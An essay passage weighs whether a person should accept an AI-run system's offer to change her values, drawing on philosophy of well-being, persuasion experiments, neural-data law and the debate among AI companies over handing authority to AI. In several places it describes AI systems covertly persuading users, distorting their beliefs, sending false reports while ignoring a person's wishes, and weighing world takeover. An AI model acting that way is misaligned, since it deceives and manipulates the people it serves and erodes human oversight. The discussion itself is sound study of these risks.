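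Gilbert's team interviewed six people from that trial, and not all of them felt like this. The implant made some more confident and in control, but it distressed others, including a patient who felt it had imposed an unwanted identity as an epileptic. They reacted differently even though they all had the same kind of device, so a trial of Ana's implant on other people might not tell her how she would feel about it.

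An animalist could say that Leggett remained the same woman throughout, while surgeons implanted and later removed a device. Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark have argued that a notebook can be part of the mind of someone who relies on it as others rely on memory. If they are right, losing the device may have removed part of Leggett's mind, even though it never sent signals into her brain. Ana could lose even more if she stored years of memories in her implant, and removing it might then threaten her identity more than implanting it did.

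## Would the change be good for the person who makes it?

Even if the woman who wakes up in the clinic is still Ana, she could be worse off. Suppose the treatment makes her more predictable and also content with a small say in what the system does. Beforehand, she lies awake at the thought of a machine overruling her about the river. A year later she sleeps well, thinks the system runs the region sensibly, and tells her brother she should have signed sooner.

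A person may be glad afterwards that she changed, but this is weaker evidence that the change was good for her than it seems. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines a woman called Deborah who is deciding when to have a baby. She has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She will love whichever child she has and won't want to swap it for another, so if she conceives now, she will be glad she did, but that is obviously not a good reason to conceive now.

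Ana's dread is also weak evidence, because she has never lived the life she is judging. People who dread retiring or moving abroad often end up enjoying it.

### Pleasure, desire and a list of goods

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of what is good for a person into three kinds. These lead to different conclusions about whether the change would be good for Ana.

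| Theory | What makes her life go well | What follows if she is content with a junior role |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Her life is happy | She is better off if she is happier |
| Desire fulfilment | She gets what she wants | It depends on which of her desires count |
| Objective list | Her life contains certain goods, such as knowledge and liberty, whether or not she wants them | She has lost some liberty, but may have gained other goods |

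By the hedonist standard, the treatment probably helps Ana because she is angry less often, and it doesn't matter that a clinic arranged this. Parfit also describes a subtler version of hedonism, in which the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric, so on this version he was better off without them. Before the treatment, Ana might likewise prefer to be frustrated and fully aware of what she has lost. But afterward she would prefer to be content, so this version doesn't settle her case.

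The usual objection to hedonism is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which simulates any experience you like. According to *The Desire Machine*, most people think plugging in wouldn't be good for you. Ana's situation is different because her say in the system is real. But if the system secretly began ignoring her wishes and kept sending her cheerful reports about the river, she would be just as happy, so a hedonist would have to conclude that she had lost nothing.

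On an objective list theory, some things are good or bad for people whatever they want. Parfit's examples of things that might be bad include being deceived or manipulated and losing liberty or dignity. By this standard, the false reports harm Ana even if she never finds out, and losing control over her life is still a loss even if she is content. But if the system does the work, she may have more time to learn, develop her abilities and enjoy what is beautiful, which might also be on the list. To tell whether she gains overall, she would have to decide how much each item counts, and people disagree about that.

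Desire theories suit anyone who thinks Ana should be the judge of her own life, but they need a rule for which desires count. If every desire counts, and you once hoped that a sick stranger would recover, the stranger's recovery makes your life better even if you never hear of it. Parfit finds this implausible and considers counting only desires about one's own life. Ana's wish that the river run wild would then not count, but her wish to be someone who protected it would. If an exile badly wanted to be a good parent and his mistakes ruin his children's lives, then on this view his own life has gone worse, even if he never learns what happened to them. By the same reasoning, Ana's life goes worse if she lets the dam go ahead after her treatment, because she has failed at something she cared about for years, however little she minds by then.

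### Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

Desire theories are even harder to defend when someone else creates the desires. Parfit imagines a man who offers to improve your life by addicting you to a drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will make sure you never run out. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. You don't want to be an addict and will always regret becoming one, but you will want each morning's injection much more strongly than you regret the addiction.

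Suppose we count each daily injection as a fulfilled desire worth 10, and your regret as an unfulfilled desire worth minus 2 a day. On this count you gain 8 a day, so the man has done you a favour. Parfit rejects this conclusion. Ignoring desires that people would rather not have doesn't solve the problem, because someone in agony would rather not have the desire for it to stop, but the agony is still bad for them. Parfit finds it more plausible to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of one considered as a whole. You would prefer not to be an addict both before and after the first injection, so on this view the addiction makes your life worse.

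This deals with some of the ways the system could change Ana. It could give her a craving every morning to approve that day's construction plan, and then supply a plan. If she would always regret having the craving, satisfying it does her no good. But the treatment she is offered would change her global preferences too. Unlike the addict, who regrets the drug for life, she would look back over her whole life and be glad she had changed.

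### Judging each life by the person who would live it

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) discusses a philosopher who could teach at Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life they chose. In a worse case, someone is deciding whether to marry and will later wish they had chosen the opposite, whatever they do.

Bykvist's solution is to ask how much each possible self would like its own life, and to ignore what it would think of the other life. Suppose Ana's ratings would be these:

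| | Rating of staying as she is | Rating of changing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana with her present values | 6 | 2 |
| Ana with her new values | 1 | 9 |

Bykvist would compare the 6 with the 9 and conclude that changing would be better for her. He would ignore the 2 and the 1, because on his view how you would feel about a life if you never led it doesn't affect how good it would be for you.

This rule can favour a life that a person would rank second whichever life they led. An example of Pettigrew's makes this easier to accept. A cafeteria offers two menus. One starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. The other starts with a pill that makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. You will prefer the ice cream to the sorbet whichever menu you choose. You should still choose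 the menu with the sorbet, because you will love what you get.

Bykvist counts only rational and autonomous preferences. Without that restriction, a clinic could exploit his rule by making Ana adore taking orders. If she then rated her new life at 90, changing would look far better than staying. Bykvist sets aside the creation of new desires, so his rule can't settle Ana's case until someone decides whether contentment that a clinic gave her is her own.

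In *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, Moreno (2025) objects to a later version of the rule, for attitudes that change during a single life. The rule works well for tastes. If you love grapes now but will dislike them when you are old, you probably don't mind your older self going without. But people also care now about what happens to them later. If you really care that your older self will own a certain ring, Moreno sees no reason to ignore this when asking how well off you are now.

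Ana's dread is more like the ring example than the grapes example. She expects a junior role to feel unpleasant, but she also minds becoming someone who no longer fights the dam. On Moreno's view, knowing this will happen can make her worse off before the treatment, even if she is better off afterwards.

### Choosing a life you can't imagine

Ana also has to know that she would rate her new life at 9. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that people in Ana's position can't know this. Paul's main example is the decision to have a first child, which people usually make by imagining what being a parent would be like.

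Paul starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned all the science of colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Beforehand, she couldn't have known whether seeing it would delight or terrify her. Paul thinks people who have never had a child are in the same position. Parents' descriptions don't help them, just as nobody can learn the taste of Vegemite from a description.

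If you can't put even an approximate value on an outcome, you can't work out which option has the highest expected utility. Cautious rules, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't help either, because you still need to know how bad the worst outcomes are. Paul concludes that neither choosing to have a child nor choosing to stay childless is rational on this basis.

The argument applies to choices that depend on what an experience would be like. Ana would sign mainly to help the river, and she can estimate how many fish the deal would save without knowing how an implant feels. But she can't decide whether the change would be good for her without considering how it would feel, and the treatment might also change her in ways she can't imagine.

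Pettigrew replies that a person can be unsure of their own future ratings just as they can be unsure of the weather. Ana could list the ratings she might give her new life and assign a probability to each. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that she would rate it 10 and a 10% chance of a 0, her expected rating is 9.

Paul accepts that people can make such lists, but worries about the evidence behind them. Someone choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream can imagine eating each. Ana would have to rely on what other treated people told her, and Paul thinks this would make such a personal choice less authentically hers. That may be a loss, but it doesn't make the choice irrational, and people often accept surgery on this kind of evidence. The reports are also weak evidence because they come from people the clinic treated to make them content. Ana could learn from the reports how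 content she would be, but not how much weight to give that contentment.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. The present self must decide on behalf of the whole group. Each self gets a weight, and the best option is the one with the highest weighted average of the values the selves give it.

Leaving out Ana's past selves, let w be the weight of her present self, so that her later self gets 1 − w. With the ratings above:

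staying = 6w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 5w

changing = 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

The two are equal when w is two thirds. By this calculation, she should stay as she is if w is higher and change if it is lower, so the treatment is the better choice even if her present values get 60% of the weight.

This version lets the changed Ana rate a life in which she would never exist. Pettigrew counts only the selves who would exist in each outcome. If Ana stays as she is and her values never change, there is no changed Ana to rate that life at 1, so staying scores 6 whatever the weights are. Changing then scores higher only if 9 − 7w is more than 6, which means w must be below three sevenths, or about 43%.

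| Weight of her present self | Staying, if both selves rate it | Staying, if only her present values rate it | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 6 | 6.2 |

Ana has good reason to use the stricter threshold of 43%, because if she refuses the treatment, the contented Ana who might feel she had missed something will never exist. This method compares 6 with 9, as Bykvist does, if her present self gets no weight, and 6 with 2 if her present self gets all the weight. In the second case she refuses the treatment, as Gandhi refuses his pill.

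Her answer therefore depends on the weights, and nobody has a formula for them. Pettigrew compares setting the weights to a moral duty in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short summary of the theory. Ana owes her future selves some weight because they will have to live with her decision. She may also owe something to her past selves if they made sacrifices for her, such as the years she spent fighting the dam. These duties leave a lot of room for choice, and she could reasonably end up on either side of 43%.

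Pettigrew also thinks people can give less weight to a future self whose values are further from their own. One of his characters, Fernando, can commit 10% of his pension to charity, although he knows that he will want the money for his children once he retires. If the weights did not depend on values, the older Fernando's preference would always decide the matter if it were strong enough. Under Pettigrew's proposal, the older Fernando gets less weight as his wishes become more extreme. This would also protect Ana from a clinic that made her adore taking orders, because a rating of 90 would count for little if it came from someone with such different values.

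### Are the two selves using the same scale?

The calculation assumes that a point means the same to Ana before and after the treatment. Pettigrew compares getting this wrong to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. Suppose the treated Ana uses numbers twice as large for the same value, so her ratings of 1 and 9 would be 0.5 and 4.5 on her old scale. If both selves rate both lives, the threshold falls from two thirds to one half. If only the selves who would exist count, changing always scores lower than not changing, because even with no weight on her present self it scores 4.5, against 6 for not changing.

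We could try to put each self's ratings on a common scale by setting its worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Pettigrew rejects this because it lets people change their ratings just by imagining things. If a man keeps thinking of more horrible tortures, his worst outcome gets worse, so the outcomes between his worst and best move up the scale, including a lemon ice cream he likes no more than before.

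Pettigrew's own method is to compare differences. After the treatment, Ana might judge that her liking for a junior role had grown by as much as she used to prefer a restored river to the river as it is. Two such comparisons would be enough to put her old and new values on the same scale. But she has to decide before she has the treatment, so she would need to rely on comparisons by people who had already had it. If the treatment made them forget how much they used to care, their comparisons would be wrong too.

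### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster took this as his model of an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox thinks the grapes are sour because they are too high, so his opinion isn't evidence of how they taste. He changes his mind without noticing, and Elster distinguished this from deliberately training yourself to want what you can have, which he thought could be reasonable.

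In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in a poor part of rural India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they began to demand better services. If welfare were only a matter of satisfied preferences, the programme would have made them worse off by making them discontented. Nussbaum concluded that people can be content without having enough, and drew up a list of things everyone should be able to do, including exercising some control over their surroundings.

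By this standard, Ana's contentment wouldn't show that a 5% say was enough. Unlike the fox, she chose the treatment knowingly, so Elster might have called her choice deliberate planning, at least if she had a decent alternative. But Nussbaum's objection applies whenever people have too little, even if they notice themselves adapting.

Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many such preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. A violinist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching, for example, hasn't necessarily fooled herself. Bruckner's test is roughly whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. The violinist can recall exactly how she came to teach and still want to do it, while the fox in Aesop's fable would have to admit that he liked grapes until he failed to reach them.

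This test is less useful for Ana because the treatment could change what she endorses. Pettigrew says that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar worry about nudges, small interventions that steer people's choices. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

A better check might be for the system to offer the treated Ana a 20% say. If she eagerly accepted, her contentment with 5% would look like resignation. If she considered the offer and declined because she would rather walk by the river than supervise dams, her contentment would look more like a real preference. But this check also fails if the clinic has made her unable to want more.

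How much contentment harms people depends partly on whether they could get a better deal. Most people today don't run anything large, and most of them don't grieve over it. If humans will be junior to AI whatever Ana does, her resentment makes her miserable and gets her nothing. But if people could win a larger share by demanding one, making them content would deprive them of it and stop them from noticing the loss.

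### Willing servants

Philosophers have debated a similar question, whether it would be wrong to build conscious robots that want to serve us. Steve Petersen has argued that it needn't be. A robot that loves doing laundry gets what it wants from life, and its designers haven't frustrated any earlier ambition, because it never had one. People also get their basic desires without choosing them, from their genes and upbringing.

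Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza are more worried. In one example, engineers build a conscious space probe that is delighted to die by flying into the Sun. They think a machine that gives up its life for a trivial human benefit has too little self-respect, however happy it is. They argue that people who create machines with the moral standing of humans should give those machines a proper sense of their own worth and the freedom to explore other values.

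Petersen's strongest argument doesn't help Ana's clinic, because the robot would otherwise never exist, while Ana would otherwise have a life she rates at 6. She also has ambitions that the treatment would frustrate. So even if it is fine to build a willing servant, it could be wrong to turn an existing person into one. But unlike the robot, Ana can consider the change before it happens.

Bykvist's and Pettigrew's methods also work better for Ana than for the robot, because the robot has no life without the change that it could rate. She could also use Schwitzgebel and Garza's standard when she negotiates. A treatment might relieve her resentment at having only a 5% say but leave her convinced that her life matters as much as anyone's and able to decide later that the deal is unfair. If it removed that conviction or that ability, she would be more like the probe, even if her 5% were completely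 secure.

### How much of the resistance is habit?

Some of Ana's resistance may come from a general preference for keeping things as they are. In one experiment, researchers gave one group of students mugs and another group large chocolate bars, then offered to let them swap. About 90% kept what they had.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposed a way to detect this bias. When someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, the test is to ask whether it would be good to reduce it. *Reversal test*, a page on the website LessWrong, uses the example of people who object to longer lives. They should either welcome shorter ones or have a good reason to think the present lifespan is about right. Only a few possible lifespans can be better than both slightly shorter and slightly longer ones, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were among them.

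Ana doesn't want being junior to bother her less, but she probably doesn't want it to bother her more either, since she would sleep even worse and quarrel with everyone. She then needs a reason to think it bothers her the right amount now. If she can't find one, she may simply be attached to the temperament she has.

Ana could reply that any change is risky. Bostrom and Ord have a second test for this reply, which they apply to intelligence but which might be adapted to resentment. In this version, a chemical gets into the region's water and makes everyone more resentful, so doctors give people a permanent treatment that brings them back to normal. Years later the chemical disappears, leaving everyone less resentful than at the start. If Ana wouldn't want to put the chemical back, she doesn't really believe that the original level of resentment was best.

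The test stops working when the clinic proposes to change the values she judges by. Suppose she would give up a kilometre of wild river for ten units of cheap electricity but no fewer. If the clinic lowered her minimum to nine, she would sometimes give up river she now wants to keep, and if it raised her minimum to eleven, she would sometimes refuse trades she now thinks are good. Both changes look bad to her, but this is not a sign of bias, because any other exchange rate would lead her to choices that are worse by her present values.

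If someone refuses to change her temperament or a skill in either direction, that is therefore some evidence of bias, because she can judge those traits by what they do for other things she cares about. Refusing to change a final value in either direction is not evidence of bias. This doesn't show that her final values are good, since someone with cruel values could refuse to change them on the same grounds.

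Ana's wish to run her own life is harder to classify. She may want this partly to protect the river and partly for its own sake, and the test applies only to the first part. She could gauge the size of each part by asking herself how much she would still mind being junior if the river were already safe.

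## Who could refuse, and who would control the change?

Nobody is forcing Ana to sign, but if most of her neighbours accept offers like hers, refusing could leave her without a job, a loan or the influence she has now.

### How an offer becomes a demand

Suppose AI systems prefer to hire, lend to and consult people whose values they can read. Ana and her neighbour compete for 12 points' worth of jobs, credit and influence, and keeping their present values is worth 4 points to each. If both or neither have the treatment, each gets 6 of the 12 points. If only one has it, that person gets 11 and the other gets 1.

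| | Neighbour refuses | Neighbour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana refuses | Ana 10, neighbour 10 | Ana 5, neighbour 11 |
| Ana changes | Ana 11, neighbour 5 | Ana 6, neighbour 6 |

Ana and her neighbour each get one more point by changing, whatever the other does. So they both change and get 6 points each, although both would have preferred that nobody changed. Nobody threatened them, and each signed a consent form. The same could happen with implants if people with faster links to AI took the jobs of people without them.

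This result depends on the two competing for a fixed amount. If AIs trusted readable people with more valuable work, the total might grow, and once it passed 20, both would gain from the treatment. Jobs and credit could grow this way, but influence probably couldn't, because more influence for one person usually means less for someone else.

In larger groups, the outcome can depend on very few people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model of crowds that also fits Ana's town. Suppose that one of its 100 inhabitants will have the treatment whatever happens, a second will have it once one other person has, a third once two others have, and so on. Everyone ends up treated. But if the second person waits for two others instead of one, only the first is treated. So a whole town's acceptance of the treatment shows very little about how many people wanted it.

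Legislators could remove the reward for changing without banning the treatment. Since 2008, US law has barred employers and health insurers from using people's genetic test results against them. If a similar law stopped AIs and employers from favouring treated people, Ana and her neighbour would split the 12 points equally whatever they did, and each would be 4 points better off refusing. But the treatment is supposed to show AIs whom they can trust, and this law would stop them from acting on that information. The law would protect people who refuse by removing most of the bargaining power that others hoped to gain.

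### Who would control the implant?

If Ana does sign, she will depend on whoever maintains her implant. Neuralink improved Noland Arbaugh's implant with a software update, without another operation. A company that can do this can also make an implant worse, by mistake or to save money, or start charging for a function that used to be free. If the implant also stimulates the brain, an update could change what the owner enjoys.

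Implant makers can also fail. Second Sight sold an implant that gave blind people limited artificial vision. It stopped making the device in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the following year, leaving more than 350 people with hardware in their eyes and no reliable source of repairs. Autonomic Technologies collapsed in 2019 after more than 700 people had received its implant for cluster headaches. Rita Leggett lost her epilepsy implant because its maker ran out of money.

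Ana could lose even more. If the system uses the implant to verify that she is still trustworthy, her 5% say might lapse when the implant stops working, but the changes to her values that she accepted in exchange would remain. Before signing, she could ask for a say that doesn't depend on any device, a copy of the software held by someone independent, and a fund to pay for repairs or removal.

She would also need to know who can read the recordings. The maker might sell them, a court might demand them, and the system could use them to find out the least she would accept.

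### What the law protected in 2026

UNESCO's member states adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. They recommended that governments protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. They also advised against using neurotechnology on children for non-medical purposes, and warned about employers using it to monitor workers. The standard isn't binding, so people couldn't sue anyone for ignoring it.

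Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought an Emotiv headset that recorded his brain's electrical activity, and then sued the American company over what it did with the recordings. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete them. The ruling showed that the protection has some force, though the case involved a device that Girardi could take off.

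In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Montana requires consent before a company collects such data. California lets people limit how companies use it, but companies don't always have to ask first. Colorado's law covers neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. California excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, so its rules on neural data wouldn't apply if the system worked out Ana's values from her shopping and emails. The state's general privacy rules might still apply.

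These state laws mostly govern who can collect and share brain data. They do little about a device that changes what someone wants, and they don't require manufacturers to keep supporting their implants. They also rely heavily on consent, which protects Ana less if the system can influence what she agrees to.

### Could conversation change people's values?

An AI might be able to change people's values just by talking to them. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots, and nobody has asked them to sign a contract like Ana's.

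AI is persuasive when people give it their attention. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

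The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants were bad at noticing which claims were false.

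The AI also persuaded people to give money. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

Most of this influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A separate follow-up after about four and a half months also found no detectable effect on donations.

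People rarely sit through a fourteen-minute argument about policy in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion during everyday conversations. They built their own chatbot and let 3,160 people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

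| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The one-point change was too small to distinguish from zero. There were few openings to bring up basic income, and 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the lack of openings doesn't fully explain the result, because people whose earlier chats offered more of them had more than twice as many conversations that included attempts at persuasion and were no more persuaded. A passing mention probably persuades people much less than a sustained argument does.

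The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the covert effect over time, so they don't support multiplying it over twenty years to predict an enormous shift. However, Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot deliberately restrained, changed only its instructions and not its training, and told participants that they were in a study. Ana's system would also control much more of her surroundings than a chatbot does.

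Both experiments measured opinions about policies, and someone can change their mind about basic income without caring any less about the poor. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) studied values more directly, in 200 American adults who thought through a decision. Those who talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gave more priority to values centred on themselves than those who used AI without a conversation, although nobody had told the chatbots to push them that way. The shift had weakened by the next task, which makes lasting change less worrying. But Ana only has to sign once, so a shift that lasted one conversation could be enough.

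Using AI can also make people want more of it. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice straight afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the preference would last.

### Letting the AI decide

People can lose influence over their own decisions even if their values stay the same. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones in which it could distort users' beliefs, make value judgements on their behalf, or lead them to act against their own values. Their example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, is close to Ana's case. An AI could convince her that her river is already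 dead, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or write her an objection to the dam that doesn't express what she thinks.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but ten million conversations could still include thousands of them. Some users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Others sent romantic messages exactly as the AI had written them, and a few regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers, some of whom work for Claude's maker, Anthropic, don't know why, though the mix of people who give feedback may have changed.

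Users also gave these conversations more approval than average. By contrast, users of the covertly persuasive chatbot found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Companies therefore have a commercial reason not to argue with users, and perhaps also to let users hand over their decisions. Ana might like an AI more and more as it gradually took over her choices.

People may also defer to AI when it is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer, although the advice was usually wrong. When there was no reward for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI and got fewer right. Paying them to be accurate partly restored their caution, so they could still judge for themselves. Ana has far more at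 stake than they did, which should make her more careful.

### When is Ana's consent worth anything?

People's consent is usually evidence that a deal is good for them, because they accept good offers more often than bad ones. Suppose half of all offers like Ana's are good. Left to herself, Ana would accept 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so if she accepts an offer, there is an 80% chance it is good. Now suppose the system is so persuasive that she accepts 95% of the good offers and 90% of the bad ones. Her acceptance then raises the chance that an offer is good only from 50% to about 51%.

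The system could weaken her consent like this without lying, by choosing which true things she heard and when. It could also spend years showing her how much calmer treated people are, to make her want the treatment before offering it. The company that profits from the treatment would then be citing a wish the system had created as proof that she wanted it.

Consent also gives permission, and people are entitled to make choices that are bad for them. But English courts don't accept permission at face value when one party has great influence over the other. If a client makes a large gift to their solicitor, or a patient to their doctor, the court presumes that the recipient used undue influence. The recipient must then show that the giver decided freely, usually by proving that the giver had independent advice. A similar rule would put the burden of proof on Ana's system, although her independent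 adviser might well be another AI, perhaps from the same company.

A waiting period could also help. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured suggests that ten months without contact would remove most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation. But their experiment doesn't show what would remain after years of contact, and Ana would find it hard to avoid a system that runs her region.

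### A project of the few?

Some critics think most people will never get the choice. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres asks who would own the computers that run uploaded minds and who could join. Torres expects technology billionaires to keep everyone else out, since they already live in gated communities and build bunkers, and sees uploading as a way for the rich to escape a world they are damaging. Torres notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has signed up with a company that offers to preserve his brain for uploading. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Torres also accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent.

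The prediction that the rich will keep others out is debatable. Subsense hopes to sell its brain interface to ordinary consumers, and companies usually make more money from many customers than from a few. The question of ownership is much harder to answer. A few owners might control everyone else by giving them access to the technology. Cheap uploading, for example, could reach billions of people and leave them dependent on whoever owns the computers they run on, who could slow them down, copy them or switch them off.

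Torres also objects that merging might dissolve people into a single digital mind and make them a different species. Even if everyone could afford to merge, many people wouldn't want to.

But a ban on merging would override people's choices too. It might stop someone with ALS from getting a speech implant, or someone like Leggett from keeping a device that made her feel more herself. Supporters of enhancement argue that people have a right to alter their own bodies and minds, and that the state shouldn't decide what kind of person they may become.

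In the payoff table, Ana and her neighbour would both vote for a ban, because it would get them 10 each instead of 6. Many athletes support rules against doping for a similar reason, since they would otherwise have to take drugs to keep up. A ban would still harm someone who wanted the treatment for its own sake. Governments could instead allow medical implants and personal experiments but forbid anyone to make jobs, loans or votes depend on them. This would leave more people free to choose, but it would be hard to enforce if other countries rewarded people for changing.

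### Staying a party without changing

People might not need to change if they could make contracts with AIs. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, proposed paying AIs for their work. He also suggested rewarding AIs that reveal a problem, such as giving a million dollars to an AI that can show that its goals aren't what its makers intended.

Such offers would be cheapest early on. Suppose an AI values money in proportion to the amount, and values taking over the world at a quadrillion dollars. If its chance of success is one in a billion billion, MacAskill's example of a very low chance, the attempt is worth only a tenth of a cent to it, so it should accept almost any payment it believes it will get.

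Getting an AI to believe an offer is the difficult part. An AI can't take a human to court for breaking a promise, and it can't easily tell whether an offer is real, since its developers might have made the same offer 10,000 times in a simulation to see how it behaved. MacAskill thinks people can largely overcome both problems, partly by building a record of always keeping their promises.

Ana would have the opposite problem, because she would have to trust the AI. One solution is for her region to pay the system for each year the river stays wild. She could then check the river and wouldn't need to know the AI's intentions. This works only while the payments are worth more to the system than the dam. If the system became powerful enough to take the money, Ana would again be relying on law, which Hanson expects to last and others don't.

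Another proposal is to build AI into the institutions of liberal democracies so that no individual can command it. An AI that always obeys its operator gives that operator enormous power, and sooner or later someone would abuse it. The proposed AI would instead serve society across generations, somewhat as universities and constitutional courts do, and would refuse to help anyone seize control. Supporters call this symbiosis between people and AI. Ana would take part as a citizen and wouldn't need an implant or a treatment.

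Her vote might have little effect, though. An AI that could resist a dictator could also resist voters who had good reason to change it, so its first designers would have a lot of lasting influence. Governments might also listen less to citizens once most tax revenue came from AI companies instead of workers.

A third approach keeps people in charge. Keep The Future Human, a website that promotes AI as a controllable tool, argues that people should be closely involved in what AI systems do and make the key decisions themselves. Where a system acts on its own, its makers should guarantee limits on what it can do. They must also give the probability of a failure and a reason to believe that number, as engineers already do for other dangerous machines. For Ana, this might be proof that the chance of the system approving a dam without a human decision is below one in a million per year. Nobody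 can yet prove anything like that about a highly capable AI, and operators who accepted such limits could lose business to rivals who didn't.

### The argument among AI companies

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should stay in charge. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. They reason that once AI is clearly better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing would be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once the cars are safer than human drivers.

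Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

In a report published by Axios, Mills quoted Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Axios stood by the report.

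In *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, Constantin (2026) explains that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeat slogans about human control while building much the same products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans.

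Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to maintain, because a handover can happen without anyone deciding on it. Ana could lose her say over the river even if nobody put an AI in charge of her region. One AI could forecast demand for electricity, another could choose the cheapest site for a dam, and a third could draft the permit. Each would complete a task, but the official who signed the permit might have no practical way to question it.

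Bentham's Bulldog openly defends a handover, and argues that voters already hand most decisions to representatives. The essay suggests a compromise in which humans keep the resources near them and AIs decide what happens in distant space. Ana might like this deal, since her river is nearby. But the essay also proposes giving political rights to digital minds, which could soon outnumber humans, and the compromise would then last only as long as the digital majority respected it.

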